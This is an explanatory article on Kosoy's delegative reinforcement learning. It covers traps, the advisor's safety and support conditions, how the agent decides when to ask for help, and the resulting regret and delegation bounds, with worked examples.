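# Stochastic near-optimal advisors and the support condition in mentor-guided reinforcement learning

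## Why an agent that cannot undo mistakes needs an advisor

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with agents that act repeatedly and learn from the results. Most of its mathematical guarantees hold only for agents that can safely try everything. Delegative reinforcement learning is a variant for agents that can't, in which the agent may hand any decision to an advisor, usually a person, and learn from watching what the advisor does. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2019) proved that such an agent can outperform its advisor, provided that the advisor never does anything ruinous and does the best thing at least some of the time. Some quite ordinary advisors don't meet the second requirement, which is called the support condition.

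### States, rewards and regret

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation from its environment, aiming for the largest expected total reward. Consider a cleaning robot in a house with a staircase. Its *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, such as its position and remaining charge. Its *actions* are moving forward, turning, and returning to the dock. The *reward* is a number it receives each round, say 1 for a minute spent picking up dirt and 0 for any other minute. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, such as "dock when the battery drops below a fifth, otherwise head for the nearest dirt". A policy can also be random, giving each action a probability. When the next state depends only on the present state and the action, the set-up is called a Markov decision process. Kosoy's theorem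 concerns Markov decision processes with finitely many states.

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count: a reward n rounds away has weight γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 rounds from now counts for about 37% of the same reward today; with γ = 0.9999, it counts for 99%. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, note that discounting by γ is much like planning over roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so agents with these two discount factors plan about 100 and 10,000 rounds ahead. Kosoy multiplies the discounted total by 1 − γ, which puts the value of every policy between 0 and 1. On that scale, losing one round's reward lowers the value by at most 1 − γ, which is tiny for a patient agent, but losing all reward from now on can lower it from 1 to 0, however patient the agent is.

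*Regret* is the expected reward of the best policy minus the agent's own expected reward. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. Each pull of the worse machine loses 0.1 in expectation, so a thousand such pulls add up to a regret of 100. Theorists care about how regret grows. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds (*linear* regret), the agent loses as much per round after a million rounds as it did at the start. If it grows more slowly than that (*sublinear* regret), the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For k slot machines and m pulls, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives √(km) as the order of worst-case regret that no algorithm can beat. With two machines and a million pulls, that is about 1,400, up to a constant factor, or roughly a seventh of a penny per pull if the prize is a dollar.

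An algorithm gets its regret that low by trying both machines until it can tell them apart. A bad pull does little harm because the agent can still do better on the next one.

### Two worlds that look the same

The cleaning robot can make one mistake that it can't make up for later, which is to drive off the top of the stairs and break. It would then be in a *trap*, a state from which an agent can never recover the long-run value it has lost.

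Kosoy shows what traps do to learning with a pair of environments. In World 1 the agent earns 1 every round for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and stays there, earning 0 forever, whatever it does. World 2 is the same with a and b swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. Counting from the first action over T rounds, and assuming the agent sticks with its first action if that turns out well, the regret is:

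| First action | Regret in World 1 | Regret in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | T |
| b | T | 0 |

A cleverer algorithm could not do better. It has seen nothing when it makes its first choice, so it has to choose the same way in both worlds. Suppose it takes a with probability p. Its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T in World 1 and at least pT in World 2. These bounds add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. This linear regret occurs for every p, so choosing at random doesn't avoid it. More computing power wouldn't help either, because the agent has no way to get the missing information before it acts.

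*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* traces a version of this example to Marcus Hutter's 2005 work. Osband and Van Roy call theirs "Heaven and hell" and stress that the agent may know everything about the problem's structure except which door is which, and still expect to lose T/2. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the same difficulty "Heaven or Hell". They write that the agent can't neglect an untried action that might lead to paradise, but can't risk it either because it might lead to disaster.

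Caution doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent has a third action, waiting, which pays 0.1 a round and changes nothing. An agent that waits forever never falls into the trap, but its regret is 0.9T in both worlds. Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of failure "Bayesian paranoia" and treats it and falling into traps as opposing dangers.

### Why resets and harmless worlds don't help a surgeon

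Theorists have mostly avoided the problem by assumption, for example by studying only environments without traps. Osband and Van Roy list several versions of this assumption. In a *communicating* process, some policy leads from any state to any other. In an *ergodic* process, which is a stronger condition, every state is reachable from every other under any policy. Kosoy's two worlds fail even the weaker condition, because no action leads out of the second state. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a related condition called *recoverability*, which requires that if an agent behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy, the reward it loses by switching late shrinks towards zero as time goes on.

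In a communicating process, an agent that makes a bad move loses roughly the time it takes to get back, and the guarantees weaken as that time grows. For a process with S states, A actions and diameter d (the time the quickest route takes between the two states hardest to connect), the same work gives a lower bound of order √(SAdm) on any algorithm's regret over m rounds. A trap makes d infinite, so guarantees that depend on d no longer limit the regret.

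The other way is to reset. In *episodic* learning, the environment returns the agent to a starting state after each episode, as when a chess program starts a new game after losing. A less obvious variant leaves the agent where it is but compares it, in each new episode, only with the best it could still do from there. Plaut and colleagues point out the odd result that an agent that has walked into Hell counts as a success, because every action is equally good from then on.

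These assumptions suit games and simulators, but not Kosoy's examples of surgery, rescue work and controlling a spaceship, since a patient, for instance, can't be reset. The usual algorithms lack a proof in these settings, and many of them also explore by occasionally picking an action at random. Kosoy observes that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. If an agent picks at random from four actions in one round out of a hundred, and one of the four is fatal, it will take the fatal action about once in 400 rounds. Practising in a simulator helps to the extent that the simulator is faithful, but Kosoy has in mind tasks where it misses some of the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations it wasn't prepared for in any laboratory.

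The agent needs to know something about the fatal actions before it acts. For any task that people can already do, somebody has that knowledge, but it is difficult to get it into the agent. Engineers can try to write it down. Plaut and colleagues describe work in which the agent starts with the exact safety constraint, or with a policy that is always safe. This is fine when the constraint is something like "never exceed this temperature". Kosoy doubts that it will work for much else, since human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. A surgeon, for example, can recognise a dangerous cut without being able to list every dangerous cut. The alternative is to let the agent ask someone who has the knowledge.

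### Asking for help

John McCarthy proposed a program that takes advice in 1959. The version that Kosoy builds on comes from Clouse (1996), *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and from a 1997 publication that followed it. In this "ask for help" setting, a learner could request an action from a teacher, carry it out as if it had chosen the action itself, and learn from the reward. It asked either at a steady rate throughout training or when it was unsure, which it judged by whether its estimates for the best and worst available actions were close together. The second rule works poorly in a maze, where the estimates can be close even when the learner isn't unsure, because one step in any direction makes little difference. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for this setting and set out to prove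 one.

In Kosoy's version, the agent sees the current state each round and either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor takes an action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees both that action and the state that follows. (How the agent decides when to delegate is a matter of keeping track of which descriptions of the world are still plausible.)

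In the two mirrored worlds, the agent needs to delegate only once. The advisor knows which world they are in and takes the action that yields reward. The agent then repeats that action forever and has zero regret.

That case is too easy because the only safe action is also the best one. If the agent can again wait for 0.1 a round, an advisor who always waits is perfectly safe, and the agent can learn from this advisor that waiting is safe. But it learns nothing about a and b, since the advisor would wait in either world. The agent can settle for 0.1 a round or guess between a and b and risk ruin. Whatever it does, its regret is at least T/2 in one of the two worlds.

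Now suppose the advisor waits 49 times out of 50 and takes the higher-reward action the other time. The agent will need 50 delegations on average to see that action. After that, it can take the action every round by itself and get a reward of 1 per round, compared with about 0.12 for the advisor.

The advisor therefore supplies both knowledge of what is safe and examples of what is good, and an advisor can be excellent at one and useless at the other. The examples can be rare because the agent observes the rewards and can judge an action once it knows the action is safe. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent cannot observe the rewards and has to infer what is good from what the advisor tends to choose, so the advisor has to favour the best action over all the others. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the agent observe the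 rewards and requires far less of the advisor, which must only avoid catastrophic actions and give some positive probability to a nearly optimal one.

The safety requirement cannot be relaxed in the same way. An advisor who takes the ruinous action once in a thousand delegations can destroy the agent while it is asking for help. Such an advisor also invalidates the inference the agent relies on, that any action the advisor takes is safe.

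Relying on an advisor largely moves the problem from the agent to the advisor. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concedes that the advisor must in some sense know the true environment, and argues that something like this is unavoidable. If one action is a trap in some worlds and necessary in others, and nobody can tell those worlds apart beforehand, then no arrangement of agents and advisors can guarantee a good result. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* calls even the weaker requirement unrealistic for humans, since it presupposes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. That rules out one of the more attractive uses, an AI that prevents disasters people can't prevent on their own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit with which Kosoy was affiliated, announced the later paper in *New paper* (2019). The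 announcement presents the work as a step towards learning systems that have a human in the loop and come with formal guarantees, but grants that the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

The objection has less force where competent people already do the job. Plaut and colleagues imagine a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and stands ready to take over in tricky situations, or a backup driver in an autonomous car. In these cases an advisor already exists, and an occasional request for help is a small burden. Their theorem requires only that the agent do about as well as this person, whom they call a mentor. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) applies asking for help to a different failure, in which an agent learns a proxy goal that matches the intended goal during training but differs from it afterwards.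 It tests experimentally whether letting such an agent consult a supervisor in unfamiliar situations helps.

### What to ask about an advisor

The *support* of a policy in a state is the set of actions the policy takes with probability above zero. The support condition requires that in every state the advisor takes some optimal or near-optimal action with probability above a fixed positive number ε. In the example with waiting, the second advisor meets this condition for any ε below 1/50, but the first doesn't meet it for any ε.

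"Every state" is a demanding phrase, because it covers situations that come up once a year as well as the daily routine. Someone who wants to rely on a particular advisor has to answer several questions:

- Does the advisor ever take an action that leads into a trap, in any state that the agent might hand over?
- Are there states in which the advisor would never take a good action, however often the agent asked?
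- How large is ε, and how many observed choices would it take to be reasonably sure of that?
- When the advisor gets something wrong, is it a different mistake each time or always the same one?
- If the condition fails, would it be enough for the agent to do as well as the advisor?

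## What the advisor must do and how the agent uses it

In Kosoy's theorem the advisor is a policy that gives each action a fixed probability in each state. For a number ε between 0 and 1, Kosoy calls such an advisor *ε-sane* if two things hold in every state:

1. Every action that the advisor takes with probability above zero is safe.
2. The advisor takes some optimal action with probability above ε.

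Both "safe" and "optimal" have exact definitions here, and an action can easily be safe without being any good.

### Safe actions and optimal actions

Let V(s, γ) be the highest value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that any policy can get from state s with discount factor γ. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the highest value an agent can get if it first takes action a in s. With finitely many states and actions, both approach limits as γ approaches 1, which Kosoy writes as V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a). An action a is safe in s if Q⁰(s, a) equals V⁰(s), so an infinitely patient agent loses no value by taking it.

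Spinning in a corner for an hour is safe for a cleaning robot, because an hour's reward is negligible over an unlimited future. Snapping off one of its two brushes is unsafe, because the robot will clean at half speed from then on. Small risks also count, since Q⁰ is an expectation. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of permanently breaking the robot is unsafe if another action avoids that risk.

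An optimal action (technically, *Blackwell optimal*) maximises Q(s, a, γ) for every γ above some threshold, so it is best for any agent that plans far enough ahead. Suppose the robot can stay in the hall and earn 0.5 a round, or earn nothing for five rounds on the way to a filthy kitchen and then earn 1 a round forever. Setting off is worth γ⁵, which is more than 0.5 when γ is above about 0.87, so setting off is the optimal action. Staying in the hall for one more round is safe, because the kitchen will still be there. But a robot that stays every round never reaches the kitchen, so it earns 0.5 a round forever instead of 1, even though each of its actions is safe.

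This is why Kosoy needs the second requirement, the support condition. The safety requirement keeps delegation harmless and lets the agent treat any action the advisor might take as safe. The support condition ensures that one of those actions is worth taking. If several actions tie for best, the advisor only needs to take one of them.

Plaut and colleagues paraphrase the support condition as a nonzero probability of taking the optimal action. With finitely many states this amounts to the same thing. If the probability is positive in every state, the smallest of these probabilities is positive too, and any ε below it will do. (How small it can be before the guarantee becomes useless is another matter.)

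### Every state and every hypothesis

Any advisor meets the requirement in a state where all actions are equally good. Once the robot lies broken at the bottom of the stairs, for example, every action earns nothing, so every action is both safe and optimal. States that no policy can reach from the start don't matter either, and the proof discards them. It keeps the bottom of the stairs, because the robot can reach it, even though it can't get back up. A commenter on *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* had worried that discarding unreachable states might limit the result to ergodic environments, which contain no traps.

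In other states the safety requirement is stricter than it looks. *Catastrophe mitigation using DRL* (delegative reinforcement learning), a follow-up from November 2017, considers an environment with a latent catastrophe, which strikes at some rate until somebody prevents it. For example, while gas is leaking in a house, every minute spent on anything else carries some chance of an explosion, so even a normally safe action like vacuuming is unsafe. The only safe course may be to deal with the leak in the best way possible, and an ε-sane advisor must then do that every time. The follow-up therefore allows a small rate of long-run loss in dangerous states.

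The agent does not know how the world responds to its actions or how the advisor chooses. It starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each pairing a description of the world with an advisor policy, and one of these pairs must be true. Kosoy also assumes that in every pair, including the false ones, the advisor is ε-sane for that pair's world.

So the theorem restricts the list of hypotheses as well as the real advisor. A designer who suspects that the advisor might be reckless can't add a hypothesis with a reckless advisor and keep the guarantee. The designer also has to check each pairing of house and advisor, rather than freely combining a list of plausible houses with a list of plausible advisors. Someone who always drives the robot through the left-hand door may be sane in a house where the stairs are on the right but insane in its mirror image, so the designer would have to leave out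 the pairing with the mirror image.

The hypotheses must all share one reward function, which depends on the state and which the agent knows. Since the agent also sees the state, it always knows its reward, unlike in the earlier setting with hidden rewards. It doesn't know which states its actions lead to. Slot machines with unknown payouts still fit, because "just won" and "just lost" can be two different states, and the agent is then uncertain about how often each machine leads to "just won".

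### How the agent decides when to ask

Before the first round, the agent works out a policy for each hypothesis. In every state this policy picks an action that is optimal under the hypothesis and that the hypothetical advisor takes with probability above ε. The support condition guarantees that there is one. The agent then gives each hypothesis the probability 1/N and proceeds in intervals of T rounds:

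1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. In each round, it looks up the best action under that hypothesis for the current state.
3. It goes through all surviving hypotheses and checks whether the advisor in each one takes this action, in this state, with probability above zero.
4. If the answer is yes for all of them, the agent takes the action. If it is no for even one, the agent delegates.
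5. It observes the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made these observations, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.
6. It drops every hypothesis whose probability is now below the discard threshold η and rescales again.

Drawing a hypothesis at random and acting on it for a while is an established method, called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling. The agent tries each plan about as often as that plan is likely to be the best one. It keeps to one hypothesis for a whole interval because a plan may need time to pay off. A robot that drew a new hypothesis every round might set off for the kitchen, turn back to the hall, and set off again.

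Kosoy's addition is the check in steps 3 and 4. It uses only the agent's hypotheses about the advisor, so it takes none of the real advisor's time. It also keeps the agent safe. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent can't take an action alone unless the true advisor might take it too, and the true advisor takes only safe actions. This holds even if the hypothesis the agent is currently acting on is completely wrong.

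The agent can take an action in a state without having seen the advisor take it there. Suppose that under some hypotheses water wrecks the robot, so the advisor never drives it across a wet floor, while under the others water is harmless. If the advisor drives it across a wet bathroom floor once, the agent can rule out the first group and clean the wet kitchen without asking. Kosoy's regret bound contains the number of hypotheses but not the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues write that it grows linearly with the number of states.

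Step 6 makes the agent willing to run small risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could block an action indefinitely. But the agent may also drop the true hypothesis. If its beliefs are accurate, each hypothesis it drops has a chance below η of being true, and it can drop at most N − 1 of them, so the total chance of dropping the true one is at most η(N − 1). With η = 0.01, this bound is 1% for two hypotheses and 49% for fifty, so a designer with a long list needs a much lower η. Kosoy also lowers η and lengthens T for more patient agents, so the designer has to decide how far ahead the agent should plan before the agent starts.

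Two special cases remain. In the first, the agent drops the hypothesis it is acting on in the middle of an interval. It then looks for an action that the advisor might take under every surviving hypothesis, takes it if there is one, and otherwise delegates until the interval ends. In the second, the agent observes something that every surviving hypothesis ruled out, such as the advisor doing what no listed advisor would do, and step 5 requires dividing by zero. This can't happen while the true hypothesis survives, and Kosoy lets the agent do anything then, for instance go back to its initial beliefs. An engineer would want a better rule, because with a real person as the advisor, this is the most likely sign that the list was wrong from the start.

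The method also needs a lot of computation. Plaut and colleagues point out that exact updating of this kind is intractable without strong assumptions. Kosoy assumes a finite list of hypotheses, and the agent also has to solve for the best policy under each one.

### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose the agent has two actions. Action a gives reward 0.5 and changes nothing. Under hypothesis H1, action b gives reward 1 and is harmless, and the advisor takes it 10% of the time. Under H2, b is a trap that ends all reward, and the advisor never takes it. The agent initially gives each hypothesis probability 1/2, and has η = 0.01 and T = 10. Both advisors are ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. Under H1, both actions are safe and the advisor takes the optimal one, b, 10% of the time. Under H2, only a is safe, so it is optimal, and the advisor always takes it.

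If the agent draws H2 for its first interval, its candidate action is a. The advisor might take a under either hypothesis, so the agent takes it ten times without delegating. It receives a reward of 0.5 per round and learns nothing, because a gives the same reward under both hypotheses. If the agent draws H1, its candidate action is b. The advisor never takes b under H2, so the agent delegates.

Suppose H1 is true. Each delegation has a 10% chance of showing b to the agent, and ten delegations have a 65% chance of showing it at least once. One sighting refutes H2, because it has probability zero under H2. From then on the agent takes b every round and earns 1 per round, while the advisor earns 0.55 on average.

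Now suppose H2 is true. The advisor always takes a, an action 0.9 times as likely under H1 as under H2, so each delegation multiplies the odds of H1 by 0.9. No single observation refutes H1, but after 44 delegations its odds are 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, and its probability has fallen below η. The agent then drops H1 and takes a from then on.

The agent makes these 44 delegations over a long stretch of time, because it delegates only in intervals for which it has drawn H1, and it draws H1 less and less often:

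| Delegations so far, all answered with a | Probability of H1 | Average wait for an interval with H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 intervals |
| 10 | 26% | 4 intervals |
| 20 | 11% | 9 intervals |
| 30 | 4.1% | 25 intervals |
| 40 | 1.5% | 69 intervals |
| 44 | 0.96%, so the agent drops H1 | none |

That comes to about 108 intervals, or nearly 1,100 rounds. In the last of these intervals, the agent drops H1 after four delegations and takes a for the remaining six rounds, because a is the only action it knows to be safe.

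If H1 is true, there is still a 0.97% chance that the advisor takes action a in all 44 delegations. The agent then drops H1 and gets only 0.5 a round forever.

With a slightly different advisor, an unlucky run of actions can lead the agent into the trap. Suppose there is a third action, c, which also pays 0.5 and is harmless. Under H2 the advisor now chooses between a and c with equal probability, while under H1 it still takes a 90% of the time, b 10% of the time, and never c. If H2 is true but the advisor's first eight actions are all a, the agent will drop H2, because that run is much more likely under H1. The next time the agent draws H1, it will take b and fall into the trap. If the agent keeps delegating until it can drop one of the hypotheses, the chance of such a run under H2 is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Setting the discard threshold is therefore partly a choice about how much risk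 of ruin to accept.

The example also shows what happens when either requirement fails. Suppose the advisor never takes b under H1 either. The agent then sees the advisor take a every time it asks, whichever hypothesis is true, so its beliefs stay at one half each. Under the same procedure, it would delegate in about half of all intervals forever and never try b.

If the safety requirement fails, the result is worse. Suppose the advisor accidentally takes b 1% of the time under H2, and the designer includes this in the hypothesis. The advisor might then take b under both hypotheses, so b passes the check. The procedure treats an action that the advisor takes once in a hundred rounds the same as one it takes every time. If H2 is true, the agent has a 50% chance of entering the trap on its first move, without asking the advisor.

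If the designer overlooks the accidents and assigns them a probability of zero, the agent will ask the advisor, but the advisor has about a 36% chance of triggering the trap over 44 delegations.

### Why the agent eventually stops asking

Kosoy's proof has to show that the agent doesn't delegate too often, since the advisor may waste most of the rounds it gets. The proof measures the agent's uncertainty as entropy, which for N equally likely hypotheses is ln N in natural units, or one bit when N = 2. An observation can raise the entropy, but on average observations lower it, and it can't go below zero. If every delegation lowers it by some minimum amount on average, the expected number of delegations is limited.

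Each delegation supplies a minimum amount of information because the advisor's action helps distinguish between hypotheses the agent still considers possible. The agent asks about a candidate action only when the advisor would take it with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent is acting on, but would never take it under at least one other surviving hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, or the agent would have dropped them.

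In the original example, the first delegation yields about 0.052 bits on average. The 44th yields only 0.007 bits, because by then the agent is almost sure of the answer. If H1 could stay under consideration at a probability of one in a million, a delegation would yield almost no information and there would be no useful minimum, so the proof needs the discard threshold. Kosoy's general minimum is roughly ηε, which limits the expected number of delegations to the order of ln N/(ηε). This bound is very cautious, allowing about 1,800 delegations in the example with two hypotheses. Kosoy compares this part of the proof to Russo and Van Roy's analysis of ordinary Thompson sampling.

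The agent also delegates when it has dropped the hypothesis it was acting on and can't find an action that the advisor could take under every remaining hypothesis. Any action the advisor then takes has zero probability under at least one of those hypotheses, and so refutes it.

A similar argument covers the rounds in which the agent acts alone on a wrong hypothesis. If its plan earns less than the hypothesis predicts, the rewards are evidence against the hypothesis. If the rewards would be the same whichever hypothesis is true, the plan is as good as any other. So the agent can't keep losing reward in this way without learning.

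The agent can also lose reward when an interval ends, because it may be in a bad place to start its next plan, such as the far end of the house. The safety requirement keeps this loss small. All the agent's actions so far have preserved the long-run value, so each switch loses at most the reward from a limited number of rounds.

The information argument in the proof works only if the agent's probabilities are exactly what the evidence warrants, and no evidence warrants dropping a hypothesis merely because it is unlikely. Kosoy therefore first analyses an imaginary version of the problem, in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to drop it. If there is no signal, the agent learns that the hypothesis it is about to drop is false, so dropping it is correct. In this version the agent never drops the true hypothesis, so it never takes an unsafe action. The real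 agent gets no such signal, but the two versions differ only if the agent drops the true hypothesis, which has probability at most η(N − 1).

### Why the agent can't just delegate every time

A sane advisor may still choose poorly, so the theorem is not trivial, even though the agent could avoid all risk by handing over every decision. Kosoy's example is a bandit problem, where the actions are slot machines and none leads into a trap. Because every action is safe, an advisor who picks machines completely at random is ε-sane for any ε below one divided by the number of machines.

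Suppose one of ten machines pays 0.9 on average and the others each pay 0.1. The random advisor earns 0.18 a pull on average. An agent that always delegates earns the same, which is 0.72 a pull less than the best machine pays, so its regret grows linearly with the number of pulls. It would have no regret only if all the machines paid the same.

Kosoy's agent does much better and never asks the advisor anything. If the advisor picks at random under every hypothesis, every machine passes the check every time. The agent then finds the best machine from the payouts, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. The advisor contributes only the knowledge that no machine is dangerous, which was already in the hypotheses.

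The bandit case also shows that ε-sanity guarantees little about the quality of advice. A random advisor would be disastrous in surgery, where some cuts are fatal, but only because it would violate the safety requirement.

### From a nearly optimal action to an optimal one

The support condition was slightly weaker when it first appeared in October 2017. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* required only that the advisor take a *nearly* optimal action with probability above ε. Its safety requirement was the same as in the 2019 paper.

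"Nearly optimal" has a much narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The post expands the value of an action in powers of 1 − γ. The first term is the long-run value, and an action is safe if it makes this term as large as possible. The next term, proportional to 1 − γ, covers rewards gained or lost once. A nearly optimal action must also be the best of the safe actions on this second term, and may fall short only in the remainder, which is of order (1 − γ)². An action that misses a one-off reward altogether is therefore not nearly optimal, but one that gets it a round later than necessary can be. With γ = 0.9999, this delay loses a ten-thousandth of one round's reward.

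*More precise regret bound for DRL*, from February 2018, replaced the nearly optimal action with a Blackwell optimal one. The post was meant to show how the regret depends on ε, the number of hypotheses and how quickly the environment settles down, and the stricter condition shortened the analysis. The post says the change is not substantial and that an extra term in the bound would cover the weaker version, which seems right because the difference is so small. The 2019 paper, which MIRI announced for the SafeML workshop at the ICLR machine learning conference, kept the stricter condition and left out the corrupt states that both posts allowed.

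For someone with a real advisor, a more important change is that the paper lets the advisor's choice depend only on the current state, whereas the two posts let it depend on the whole history. The paper's restriction makes ε easier to find but excludes advisors whose behavior changes over time. For example, an advisor might take the best action with probability 1/2 at the first request, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. The probability is never zero, but it eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0. The posts' definitions cover this advisor and classify it as insane, while the paper's definition of an advisor excludes it.

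None of these versions helps with an advisor who acts reasonably well but never optimally. *Catastrophe mitigation using DRL* covers that case with a more flexible definition, which it uses as a step in a longer proof. The definition replaces the optimal policy with any *reference policy* the designer chooses. The advisor must take the reference policy's action with probability above ε in every state, and the agent then does nearly as well as the reference policy if it is patient enough. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot never drives it along the most efficient route, but makes the moves of a sensible cleaning routine often enough to meet this condition. The designer can then choose that routine as the reference and get a guarantee relative to it.

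The safety requirement changes with the reference. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the long-run value of following the reference policy afterwards. This can forbid actions that are safe in the original sense. For example, the owner may no longer park the robot in a room with a closed door if the routine has no step for pushing doors open, because the robot would sit there forever under the routine, even though a better policy would get it out.

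## How small the probability can be and how to estimate it

Kosoy's theorem holds for any ε above zero, but the agent learns slowly from an advisor who rarely takes a good action. The 2019 paper's bounds on the agent's regret and on the number of delegations both rise as ε falls.

### The regret bound

Suppose that each of the N hypotheses is true in turn, and average the agent's regret over all of them, on the scale from 0 to 1. For any discard threshold η and interval length T, Kosoy proves that

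average regret ≤ C × [ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N/η) + (1/ε + A) × (1 − γ)T ln N/η²]

Here A is the number of actions, and C is a constant that is the same for every problem, though Kosoy doesn't calculate it. The symbol t̄ measures how much reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake. Each hypothesis has a steepest slope, which is the fastest that any state's value changes as the discount factor rises from γ to 1, and t̄ is the average of these slopes over the hypotheses. In the earlier example, the robot in the hall is five rounds away from the kitchen, so its value is γ⁵. The slope of γ⁵ approaches 5 as γ approaches 1, which matches the five rounds of reward lost on the trip.

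Each term in the brackets stands for a different way of losing reward:

- ηN covers the runs in which the agent drops the true hypothesis, after which it may lose everything.
- t̄/T is the cost of changing plans at the end of an interval. Longer intervals mean fewer changes.
- √((1 − γ)T ln N/η) is the reward the agent loses by acting alone on a wrong hypothesis.
- The remaining term is the cost of delegating, and it is the only one that contains ε. The proof takes the limit on delegations, of order ln N/(ηε), and writes off the whole interval in which each one happens, which brings in T. It also multiplies by another 1/η, because the agent may give the true hypothesis a probability as low as η.

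The number of actions appears because the proof assumes that ε is below 1/A. With two actions, the bound is therefore hardly better for an advisor who takes the best action 90% of the time than for one who chooses by tossing a coin.

The designer chooses η and T. A high η makes it likelier that the agent drops the truth, while a low one makes delegation expensive. Kosoy balances the terms by making η proportional to the fourth root of (1 − γ)(1/ε + A), and T inversely proportional to it. If γ is close enough to 1, this gives a bound that holds whichever hypothesis is true:

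regret < C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t̄ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

With two actions, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises 1/ε + A from 12 to 10,002, a factor of about 830. The regret bound grows with the fourth root of 1/ε + A, so it becomes about 5.4 times larger.

Because 1 − γ is under the same root, the agent has to plan about 830 times as far ahead to bring the bound back down. For example, take two hypotheses, two actions, t̄ = 5, and one decision per second. If C were 1, the agent would need a planning horizon of about a year to get the bound on regret down to 0.1 with ε = 0.1, and about 840 years with ε = 0.0001.

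The number of hypotheses, N, affects the bound even more than ε does. The bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), so going from two hypotheses to fifty multiplies it by about 190. Part of this growth comes from turning a bound on the average into a bound for every hypothesis, which introduces a factor of N.

### How often the agent has to ask

For any number K, the probability that the agent delegates more than K times is at most

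C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t̄ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4) + (C/K) × [N⁶ (ln N)³ × (1/ε + A)³/(1 − γ)]^(1/4)

The part without K is the regret bound again. It covers runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis, because the proof doesn't bound the number of delegations in those runs. The part with K grows as the 3/4 power of 1/ε + A. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.0001 multiplies 1/ε + A by about 830, but this part by only about 155. The increase is smaller because the number of delegations is proportional to 1/(ηε), and the designer has raised η by a factor of 5.4 to compensate for the smaller ε.

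In the example with one decision per second, the scale of this bound is about 1,000 delegations during the year, or three a day. With ε = 0.0001, it is about 870,000 delegations, still three a day but over 840 years.

These figures rest on the minimum amount of information that a delegation provides. Kosoy's exact expression for it is

η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))

in natural units. For small ε this is close to ηε/2.7. Dividing ln N by it gives the cap on expected delegations. The table compares the cap with what happens in the earlier example of H1 and H2, where b is either the better action or a trap, with η = 0.01. The last column gives the number of delegations after which the agent drops H1 if it never sees the advisor take b.

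| Probability of b under H1 | Cap on expected delegations | Delegations before the agent drops H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,800 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 19,000 | 458 |
| 0.001 | 190,000 | 4,593 |
| 0.0001 | 1.9 million | 45,949 |

The cap is about 41 times too high in every row, so the bound correctly gives how the number of delegations depends on ε but greatly overestimates the number itself. It assumes that every delegation provides the least possible information, which is 0.00055 bits for ε = 0.1. In the example, the first delegation provides about 95 times that amount and the 44th provides 13 times that amount.

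The gap between the cap and the actual number of delegations widens as η falls. If the designer lowers η from 0.01 to 0.0001, the cap for ε = 0.1 rises a hundredfold, to about 180,000, but the delegations in the example only double, from 44 to 88. Kosoy's bound has to hold for any list of hypotheses, including lists far more difficult than this pair. A designer with a short list can simulate the agent on each hypothesis and get a much better forecast than the theorem provides.

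### When nobody knows ε

Kosoy's method of choosing η and T requires a value for ε. A designer who doesn't know ε can assume a smaller value for more patient agents, for example ε = √(1 − γ). An agent that plans 10,000 rounds ahead would then use ε = 0.01, and one that plans 100 million rounds ahead would use ε = 0.0001. As agents become more patient, the assumed value eventually falls below the true one, and from then on the bound holds. The regret still shrinks to zero, but with this choice the bound falls only as the eighth root of 1 − γ instead of the fourth. The assumed ε must shrink more slowly than 1 − γ, because otherwise the agent might have to wait for its whole planning horizon to see one good action.

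The drawback is that nobody knows, for any particular agent, whether the assumed ε is already below the true value, so the guarantee only applies to sufficiently patient agents.

Another option is to put several guesses on the list of hypotheses, such as versions of H1 in which the advisor takes b 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. This is sensible, but it lengthens the list, and the proof applies only if one of the guesses is exactly right.

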